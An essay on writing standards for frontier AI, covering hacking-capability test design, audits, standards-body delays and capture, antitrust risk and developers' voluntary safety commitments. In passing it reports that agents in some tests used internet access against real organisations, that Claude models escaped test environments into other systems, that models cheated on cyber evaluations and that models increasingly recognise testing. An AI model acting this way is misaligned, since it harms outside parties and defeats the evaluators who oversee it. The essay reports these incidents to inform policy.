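Real hackers have internet access, so AISI used to give it to agents in some of its tests. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) it reported tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. Requiring open internet access in a standard would be dangerous, but forbidding it may lead testers to underestimate what a criminal could do with the model. In either case, the clause has to list the software the model gets.

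It also has to set a limit on how much computing an agent may use. AISI found in July that raising this limit changes the capability that testers measure, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving.

**The number of attempts.** Suppose the test has 100 tasks and two models each solve 30 percent of them on average with one attempt per task. Model A always solves 20 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 60. Model B has a 30 percent chance of solving each task. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, their expected scores are as follows.

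| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 35% | 51% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 39% | 83% |

Both models would score below a 35 percent threshold on one attempt and above it on three. A single-attempt score also doesn't show whether a model will improve slightly with more attempts or solve most of the test. For hacking, it makes sense to count the best of several attempts, because an intruder can usually try again and can see when an attack has worked. For a medical assistant, which has to be right the first time, the average would be a better measure.

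In the earlier example, the model had one attempt per task and scored 30 out of 100. If the tasks are a random sample of all the hacking tasks that matter, the standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either way, from 21 to 39 percent. The 35 percent threshold lies inside this interval, so the test hasn't clearly shown whether the model is above or below it.

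Repeating the same tasks without limit would only cut Model A's margin from 9 points to 8, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 100 tasks are in the test. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 tasks. If the clause were only about the 100 tasks in the test, Model A's margin would be about 4 points on a single run, which would put it just below the threshold. The clause therefore has to state whether the score describes performance on the test or the wider ability.

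The network's advice to keep separate tasks for adjustment makes the problem worse. A developer that starts with 100 tasks and follows the suggested split might have 25 left for the reported score, and a score of around 30 percent on 25 tasks has a margin of error of 18 points. The network calls the split a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks matters more than the percentage. Someone therefore has to write several hundred good hacking tasks and keep them secret so that developers don't train on them.

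The drafters must decide whether to require safeguards when the interval includes the threshold. If the clause required them only for a model clearly above 35 percent, a developer would benefit from running a small test. If its model solved 13 of 25 tasks, or 52 percent, the interval would reach down to about 32 percent, and the developer could release the model without safeguards. If the clause instead required safeguards unless the model was clearly below 35 percent, the developer would have a reason to run more tasks, because only a larger test could honestly show that a model scoring 30 percent was clearly below the threshold.

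Put together, the clause might read:

> Before release, the developer must test the exact model version it will release, with refusals switched off, on at least 400 hacking tasks that it has not used to adjust the test. The model gets a command line, a listed set of security tools and no connection outside the test network. It gets five attempts at each task, each with a fixed computing budget. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds without cheating. The developer must report the percentage solved with a 95 percent interval. The developer must apply the safeguards listed in the annex before release unless the whole interval is below 35 percent.

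This is much better than the original seven words, and an auditor could check nearly all of it from the logs. Identifying cheating would take the most judgement. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a standard would have to define it carefully. A model that finds an answer file left behind by mistake hasn't shown that it can break into a computer, but one that finds an unplanned route into the target may have.

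Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which weakens any fixed test.

The clause gives no reason for setting the threshold at 35 percent rather than 20 or 60. Statistics can show whether a model has reached the threshold, but the threshold itself should depend on how much harm a model at that level could do and how likely that harm is. Ziosi and colleagues often found this link between threshold and risk missing from developers' frameworks. Where companies agree on thresholds, they agree mainly on the wording. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, gives examples such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Two companies can use the same wording and still disagree about which model has reached the threshold.

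### Who checks the records

Someone outside the company still has to confirm that the company ran the test as required. Public testers such as AISI could do this in principle, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still relies on frontier labs' goodwill for access to models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is the most developed proposal for private checks. Independent auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, much as accountants verify a company's finances. They would examine the whole company, not only the models it sells, because a model can do harm inside the company or be stolen from it. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and wider social effects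 such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Access | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI generally |
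| AAL-2 | Risks across the company | More confidential information, and less reliance on the company's statements | The next step they propose for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, taking less for granted | Deeper than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, with enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The deepest | Not yet feasible |

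The confidential information could include the model's inner workings, details of its training, records of how the company used its computers, board papers and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few of the auditors might examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

The hacking clause shows why the level matters. An auditor can use logs provided by the developer to recalculate the score and confirm that the model had five attempts at each task. But the developer may have run the whole test ten times and handed over only the logs from the run with the lowest score. Records of computing use could reveal the other nine runs, which is a good argument for AAL-2's wider access. It would also help if the developer had to register its plan before testing, a practice the network recommends.

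At present, no audit can rule out deliberate deception by a company. Audits are still useful because companies are more likely to cut corners than to forge records, and a routine audit can catch a missing test or a score that doesn't match its logs. But regular audits failed to reveal serious problems at several certificate authorities, and those auditors had clearer rules to apply than AI auditors do.

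Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against weak audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate non-profit body, with government-approved standards, would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The group also calls for an urgent search for alternatives to having the audited company pay. Some of the group work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would presumably gain from more demand for audits, though this is hard to avoid when so few people have the expertise.

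An audit also goes out of date, because a developer may change a model within days of the auditor's visit. A certificate valid for three years would therefore be a poor fit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Matters that change more slowly, such as who can stop a release, would get a thorough review from time to time, while software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

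### Disclosure before thresholds

If nobody can yet justify a threshold, standards bodies could begin by standardizing the test method and what developers must disclose. A developer would have to run an agreed kind of test and publish the settings, the score and its uncertainty, but no score would count as a failure. I think this is the most realistic way to start.

Leaving the risk threshold out of a standard suits the way standards bodies work. Engineers can settle by technical argument how to calculate an interval or which settings to record. How much risk the public should bear is a question of values, and Nottingham warns that consensus processes are bad at settling such questions. A legislature or regulator could set the threshold later, when it had comparable results from many models. *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work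 if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait, so the law is meant to generate the evidence they need.

Evaluators have begun to work out what to disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends giving readers enough to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous material, such as questions about chemical weapons or working techniques for bypassing safeguards.

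Keeping the test questions secret also keeps them out of training data. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST provides, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Alexandra Kelley, 2026). But outsiders can't repeat the test, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions, which is easier if the holder isn't a developer.

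Disclosure alone would change some decisions, but developers could still publish an alarming score and release the model the next day. A developer that wants to test carefully but fears a less careful rival could see what the rival had done. Customers and insurers could ask about a bad score, and a company that published a false one would risk action by the Federal Trade Commission. A developer that doesn't care about these consequences would carry on as before, and the month of testing would still delay its release.

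The method can't be kept entirely separate from the threshold either. In the example, Model B scores 30 percent with one attempt at each task and 83 percent with five. A committee that chose one attempt instead of five, perhaps to save money, would change whether Model B needs safeguards, while a legislator who later moved the threshold from 35 percent to 50 would not.

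## Is the consensus process fast enough, and who controls it?

If a committee's choice of test method can settle whether a model needs safeguards, then how long the committee takes and who influences it both matter. Standards bodies' reputation for slowness is partly deserved. At least one cryptographic standard was published with a weakness that an intelligence agency almost certainly put there.

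### Four timetables

| Document | Start | Finish | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLS 1.3 | First draft, April 2014 | RFC, August 2018 | 4 years 4 months |
| An ordinary ISO standard | Approval of the project | Publication | 18, 24 or 36 months |
| European standards for the AI Act | European Commission's request, May 2023 | Target of late 2026, after a missed deadline in 2025 | About 3½ years |
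| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | First meeting, September 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | A little over 9 months |

Developers release frontier models much faster than standards bodies write standards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 about five months later, in November. At that pace, a developer would release four or five models while ISO wrote a standard on a two-year schedule, and about ten in the time it took to write TLS 1.3. A set of hacking tasks chosen when drafting began could be too easy for every leading model by the time the standard was finished, while a rule that a named executive must approve each release would stay useful much longer.

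But companies can adopt a specification before it is published. Chrome turned on hybrid post-quantum key exchange more than two years before the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* became an RFC in August 2026. Some of the delay to TLS 1.3 was useful. Trials showed that firewalls and similar equipment broke some connections, so the working group made the new version's opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2.

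AI developers could use a draft test in the same way. Slow publication does the most harm when a company won't act until a law or a customer refers to a finished standard, a situation the EU created.

### Europe's standards slip, and the law slips with them

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems are the best recent test of leaving a law's technical detail to standards bodies, although they cover uses such as credit scoring and hiring, not the training of frontier models. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies made up of national standards organisations, to write that detail. They were supposed to finish by August 2025.

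They had to start before lawmakers had agreed on the final text of the Act, and they couldn't simply copy ISO and IEC's work. Roberts and Ziosi note that existing international standards were inadequate for parts of the law, and ISO's approach to risk concerns an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects other people's safety and rights. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people also slowed AI standards work in general, because newcomers who could attend only some of the time reopened questions that the regulars had almost settled.

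CEN and CENELEC announced what they called exceptional measures in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

A month later the Commission proposed to delay the law itself. According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk rules would have taken effect six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or twelve months after for AI built into products, with a final date for each. This would have given companies that disliked the rules a reason to drag out the committee work. A comparison by the law firm Pinsent Masons shows that Parliament and the member states kept the final dates but dropped the link to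 the standards.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have to comply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and those embedded in products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to missing standards. Late standards therefore contributed to the public waiting 16 months longer for legal protection from stand-alone systems and a year longer for protection from embedded ones.

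Even if CEN and CENELEC meet their target this month, the Commission still has to cite each standard in the EU's Official Journal before following it gives companies any presumption of compliance. Another delay would no longer move the law's dates automatically, though legislators could amend them again.

### A code written in nine months

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which do cover frontier developers, took effect on August 2, 2025, long before any European standard for them could be ready. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to use until a standard was ready. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups commented on three drafts. The experts published the final version on July 10, 2025, ten weeks late.

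The process was fast because the participants didn't have to agree. The experts decided what to write, nobody voted, and objectors had no right to block the text or to get a reasoned reply. The Commission and the member states then judged whether the result was adequate. Corporate influence remained a worry even without consensus, because model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and campaign groups complained that this gave them privileged access.

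The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires developers to write a safety framework, evaluate their models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

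These signatures are only promises to adopt the practices. They also depended on the law, since a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. The code is therefore good evidence that a small group with a legal deadline can write quickly, but poor evidence that a voluntary standard would attract the same companies. Encouragingly, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which suggests that safety may be easier to agree on than copyright, where developers would have to make concessions to publishers.

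### A random-number generator with a back door

Slow, careful review ought at least to catch a bad standard. In the case of Dual EC DRBG it failed for years.

Encryption software needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict. NIST published Dual EC in 2006 as one of four recommended ways to generate them. Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the NSA supplied without explaining how it chose them. At each step the generator derives a secret number r from its internal state. It multiplies Q by r and outputs most of the result, then multiplies P by r to get its next state.

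Suppose an attacker picked the points so that P = dQ and kept d secret. Multiplying an output point by d gives d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, which is the generator's next state. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. The attacker can then predict every later number and read messages encrypted with keys made from them.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept Dual EC in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents about weakening commercial encryption, and NIST quickly advised against using Dual EC. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) accuses the NSA of manipulating NIST, ISO and ANSI into standardising Dual EC. Bernstein is a cryptographer and a long-standing critic of the NSA, but he can quote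 the agency's own budget document, which set the goal to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

Dual EC was so slow that few engineers would have chosen it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a popular software toolkit. Default settings, which moved most web traffic to post-quantum encryption, can spread a sabotaged method just as efficiently.

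An AI test could have a similar weakness. If the drafters chose tasks that a favoured developer's model does badly, the model would look less dangerous than it is. The warning sign with Dual EC was a pair of numbers that nobody would explain, so drafters of AI tests should have to explain how they chose the tasks. This is harder when they keep the tasks secret.

### The banks take their version elsewhere

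Older versions of TLS let a server use the same secret key for years. Banks copied that key to monitoring equipment on their own networks so they could decrypt traffic and search it for fraud, malware and faults. TLS 1.3 uses a fresh key for each connection, so someone who steals the server's long-term key can't decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. In September 2016, more than two years into the drafting of TLS 1.3, a representative of an American banking group asked the IETF to keep the old method.

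The working group refused. The request came late, and anything that let a bank's monitoring equipment read the traffic could help a thief or a government read it too. Proposals to add optional monitoring failed to win consensus over the next two years.

Supporters took the idea to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body with paying corporate members. ETSI published "Enterprise TLS" in late 2018, within months of TLS 1.3. In this variant, the server reuses one key, which the server's owner can share with monitoring equipment. A visitor's browser works normally and can't easily detect the variant. The IETF objected to the name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security.

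An open body can evidently turn down a rich industry, but it can't stop that industry from getting a standard somewhere else. In June 2026, *WG Last Call* (Salowey, 2026) reported that the IETF working group had agreed to forbid reusing these keys in TLS 1.3, which it had previously only advised against. A server that follows ETSI's version would apparently now violate the IETF's standard, though the violation could go unnoticed.

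Digital rights groups criticised ETSI's variant, but the public backlash that Mueller and Yoo count on works poorly when users can't see which standard a company follows.

### Post-quantum encryption without a backup

The IETF's most bitter recent dispute is about a nine-page document, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026). It describes how to use ML-KEM alone, without the elliptic-curve half of the hybrid that browsers use. Connolly first proposed this in March 2024.

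Much of the demand comes from buyers who follow US government rules. Bernstein quotes NSA staff who said the agency didn't expect to support hybrids in national security systems and was looking for products with standalone ML-KEM. A Cisco employee wrote that his company would implement it because customers were willing to buy it.

Paul Wouters, the IETF area director responsible for the working group, summarised the main arguments in November 2025. The table adds some arguments from Bernstein and from Lee's *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026).

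| Issue | For publishing | Against publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown flaws | Nobody has found a basic flaw in ML-KEM | The elliptic-curve half would limit the damage, as it did when researchers broke SIKE |
| Cost | One algorithm is simpler to build and maintain than two | The second costs 32 bytes and under a millisecond, and software already includes the hybrid |
| The future | Elliptic curves will offer little protection once large quantum computers exist | Nobody knows when that will be |
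| Demand | Buyers and other standards bodies need a stable text to refer to | The NSA can buy what it likes without the IETF, whose endorsement would influence everyone else |
| What an RFC means | It can state that the IETF doesn't recommend the method | Many readers take any RFC as approval |

Bernstein supports the argument about unknown flaws with NIST's own competition, in which he counts 48 percent of the 69 first-round entries as now broken. He also points out that one NSA programme requires two independent layers of encryption. For ordinary websites, the objectors have the stronger technical case because the backup adds so little overhead. But that doesn't settle whether the IETF should document a method that some companies will use anyway. The method is already included in software and has its official code numbers.

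The two sides disagree about what consensus requires more than about the numbers. When the chairs asked in April 2025 whether the group should take up the draft, Wouters counted 23 people in favour, 6 against and 1 ambivalent. Bernstein counted 22 to 7, because he left out Connolly herself and treated the ambivalent person as an opponent. Wouters thought the remaining objections reflected personal views of risk that others didn't share. Bernstein argues that general agreement means nearly everyone, and that the chairs have to try to resolve each objection and explain why if they override it. He cites ISO and IEC's definition in support, though 22 to 7 would just have met the thresholds those bodies use for votes by their national members.

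The working group then held three "last calls" on whether to publish. After the first, in December 2025, the chairs found no consensus for the draft as it stood. In the second, Bernstein counted 22 statements against and 21 in favour. The chairs called a third in June 2026, saying that circumstances had changed. The group had agreed to mark a hybrid method as recommended, and three other bodies that write standards for wireless networks had expressed support or asked for a stable reference. The chairs said they would drop the draft if there was still no rough consensus.

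On July 19 the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had arrived at this figure, but the chairs declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic, a security consultant, finds the decision defensible, but not the lack of explanation for the count.

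The chairs had a reason to discount newcomers' opinions. Lee had urged readers of an outside mailing list to oppose the draft before "the vote" closed. Dukhovni (2026) replied on that list that publication would only give a stable description to those who chose to use the method, and complained that such campaigns undermined the process. A body that anyone can join can't judge consensus just by counting supporters and opponents, but if its chairs decide whose opinions count, they should explain how.

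By October 12, 2026, the IETF had approved the draft, which was waiting for an editor to prepare it as an RFC. The RFC will be informational, with a label indicating that the IETF has made no statement about the method's suitability, while the hybrid is on the standards track with a recommendation. A parallel dispute about signatures ended similarly. In its *Document Action*, the IETF approved an informational specification for using ML-DSA on its own, after some participants had appealed and others had privately threatened to.

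Both sides have gained new arguments since then. The route for certified hybrids that Ivezic found in NIST's October report means fewer buyers need ML-KEM alone to meet government rules. But if the December warning concerns common elliptic curves, as the security firm Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) also suggests, the backup is weaker than the objectors assumed. Doubts about each half of a hybrid still seem a good reason to use both.

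The NSA got this far without having to control the working group, because its purchasing rules gave suppliers a reason to ask for the document. A large government customer could shape an AI safety test in the same way, for better or worse, by announcing which test it will accept.

### Drafts and arguments written by AI

Lee's campaign needed people, but in 2026 participants began to worry about software that could write objections and proposals in any quantity. Nottingham's talk at the IETF's Vienna meeting, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, described groups flooded with AI-generated drafts and participants who sent long AI-assisted messages. Some contributors appeared to be partly or fully autonomous bots.

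Writing a draft or following a mailing list for months used to take effort, so doing either showed commitment. AI has made both easy. It has also weakened the IETF's motto of "rough consensus and running code", because a working program no longer proves that an engineer understood the design. Nottingham suggested that openness may have become a vulnerability, and warned that experts won't bring serious work to "a circus".

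He doesn't want to ban these tools. They can translate a contribution into English or explain a long dispute to a newcomer, which would help smaller organisations that find standards work too expensive. He has written some himself, including instructions that tell a model to ground its claims in real sources and leave the human to understand and send the message. The policy questions he raised remain open. The IETF could require people to disclose AI use, but he doubted whether it could enforce that. It could also refuse to consider a draft until participants agree on a problem worth solving.

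This would matter even more for a frontier AI standard, because the companies it would bind have the best tools for producing plausible text. A developer could delay a test without winning the argument, by submitting hundreds of detailed comments that the committee would have to answer.

### What competitors may agree on

Rivals that meet to decide how they will all behave risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured companies can sue for triple damages. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they are much harsher on bare agreements to fix prices or limit output.

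Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can use a standards body against their competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a widely adopted safety code would allow plastic conduit. They paid for people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost 394 to 390. The Court refused to treat this as protected political lobbying. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers linked to one manufacturer used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe. The Court held the society itself liable.

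Enforcing a standard can also expose companies to antitrust claims. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a burner maker alleged that a gas association had unfairly denied its product a seal of approval and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. AI companies that wrote a test together and then jointly cut off a developer that failed it could face the same kind of claim, particularly if the test was subjective.

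*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the case that bears most directly on a collective slowdown. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that antitrust law does not permit the defence that competition itself is harmful. If AI developers agreed to release models more slowly because racing is dangerous, their justification would sound much like the one the Court rejected. Cooperation on safety can also slow safety down. In 1969 American carmakers settled government charges that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls.

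Developers' legal risk is therefore fairly low when they agree in an open process on how to measure a model's hacking ability and each decides alone what to do with the result. The risk is greater if they promise one another to spend a month on tests before every release, and greatest if they agree to pause together. In the coordination model, simultaneous commitments do the most good, but they also carry more legal risk. A law requiring the tests would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a government rather than an agreement among themselves.

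The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's standard-setting before finding it illegal, and a body that notifies the government of its work is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. To qualify, a body must have an open process with a balance of interests, consensus and a right of appeal. The act doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover conduct such as sharing prices or dividing up markets. A body run only by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might struggle to qualify because it would leave out their rivals.

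EU competition guidelines similarly treat a standard as low-risk when anyone can help develop it, the process is transparent and nobody has to follow the result. In both the US and the EU, then, the standards that carry the least antitrust risk are voluntary ones, which reluctant developers can most easily ignore.

### Making the process faster and fairer

One way to speed up the process is to publish a provisional specification. ISO and IEC let outside organisations submit their own specifications for approval, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that the lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture easier. They also describe NIST's "zero drafts", preliminary texts developed with public input before NIST passes them to a standards body. Zero drafts seem safer because outsiders can object while the text is still easy to change. An interim specification should also expire on a fixed date, as the IETF's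 drafts do after six months. Otherwise, a company that prefers a weak interim version has a reason to delay the final one.

The speed of revision matters as much as the speed of the first edition. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, and at its 2026 pace Anthropic would make roughly twelve frontier releases in that time. Roberts and Ziosi's two layers would help, but they would give a lot of power to whoever writes the detailed tests. To limit that power, the standard could let that group make a test harder on its own but require a full ballot to make it easier.

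Balance rules can limit capture. Under ANSI's norm for safety standards, no single type of interest, such as AI developers, should hold more than a third of committee seats. The rule works only if the committee considers members' financial ties as well as their job titles, since an academic whose laboratory depends on a developer's money may vote like one of its employees.

Appeals are harder to get right. At the IETF, a complaint goes first to the working group's chairs, then to the area directors, the technical leadership and finally the Internet Architecture Board. Bernstein began this process in April 2025, and the board denied his latest appeal on June 30, 2026. Much of that time was spent arguing about the form of his complaints, including whether they could link to an outside website. He considers this evasion, though his account is one-sided. Even so, appellants would have more reason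 to trust a decision if someone outside the chain made it by a fixed date. A developer could also use appeals to delay a costly test for a year or more. Keeping the interim version in force until the appeal ends would remove most of the benefit of stalling.

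## What AI developers have adopted by agreement so far

Since 2023 the leading developers have made several agreements that, unlike the EU's code of practice, were not backed by a law. Most of the large companies then published the documents they had promised. They have rarely committed to stop work when a test goes badly, and in February 2026 the company with the clearest commitment of that kind withdrew it, partly because its rivals weren't bound by one.

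### From the Frontier Model Forum to Seoul

Four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes accounts of how its members test models and helps fund outside research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This cooperation is useful but fairly easy, since a company that warns its rivals about a new way around safeguards gives up little and will get their warnings in return. The Forum doesn't check whether its members run the tests it describes.

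Also in July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Those zeros may be too harsh, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But they show that outsiders could not tell whether most signatories had kept that commitment.

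The next agreement was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined when a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that point.

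By December 2025 the evaluation group METR listed 12 companies with a published framework, all of them Seoul signatories.

| When the first framework came out | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft only) |
| Not on METR's list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

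The Seoul agreement did not prompt the first three frameworks. Most of the early 2025 frameworks appeared within weeks of the deadline, so those companies probably wrote them because of the agreement or because they did not want to arrive in Paris without one. Critics of standards would predict this pattern, in which an agreement spreads a practice the leaders already had. xAI promised to finish its draft within three months and took six. The eight companies missing from METR's list faced no penalty. California and the EU have since begun to require frameworks from large developers, so newer frameworks are weaker evidence of what voluntary agreement can achieve.

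### How much practice varies

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The best framework scored 35 percent and the worst 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing treatment of every criterion would have scored 52 percent. A "trailing-edge" standard, which only collects what companies already do, could therefore raise even the leader's score by about half, so the case for such standards is stronger than their critics allow. But a standard of this kind would have little to draw on for when to pause development, because almost no company said at what level of capability it would do so.

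The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their written frameworks. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers a D or worse. Another panel might grade differently, but the gap between the first three companies and the rest is wide. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that companies' frameworks still differed in the risks they covered and in what happened when a model reached a threshold.

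The Seoul text left room for such differences. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Both sides had an argument, because the text calls for transparency but sets no date for publishing test results. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety document for it in August.

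Some AI developers have adopted expensive safeguards without being ordered to. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against biological and chemical misuse, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. The protection included programs that screen conversations, an earlier version of which had increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 percent in Anthropic's tests. Two months later OpenAI applied its own stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent, for much the same reason. Each company did what it had written in advance that it would do at that point, and neither was following a published standard. However, the safeguards didn't require either company to hold back a product for long.

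AI developers' safety record in 2026 is mixed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Within about a year, then, OpenAI had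 apparently ignored a safety warning and later delayed a product over safety concerns, although no agreement among developers required the delay.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous faster than it could improve its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. Of the policy's promises, this one matters most for a race between developers, and it didn't depend on what other developers did.

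Other companies had made more cautious commitments. Google DeepMind warned in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had a narrower exception in a footnote. These clauses fit the case in the adoption model where a practice is worth keeping only while enough others keep it.

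In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

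Competition wasn't the only reason Anthropic gave:

- The science of testing had turned out to be less exact than it had hoped, so a model could spend a long time in a zone where nobody could say whether it had passed a threshold.
- Governments had moved towards promoting AI rather than restricting it.
- Some of the security it had promised for later models, enough to keep out the best-resourced states, was probably beyond any single company without government help.

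The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outsiders will review some of these reports. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it would still consider delaying development if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on reporting but worried that danger could now increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

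Anthropic's explanation is limited evidence of its motives, because a company that simply found its promise inconvenient would probably have given the same reasons. Anthropic was also growing very quickly at the time, and the first of its other reasons would apply even if it had no competitors. Still, Anthropic had made the promise voluntarily, had advertised it for more than two years and knew that dropping it would bring bad publicity. If reputation couldn't keep Anthropic to a burdensome promise its rivals hadn't made, it is unlikely to do so for companies that care less.

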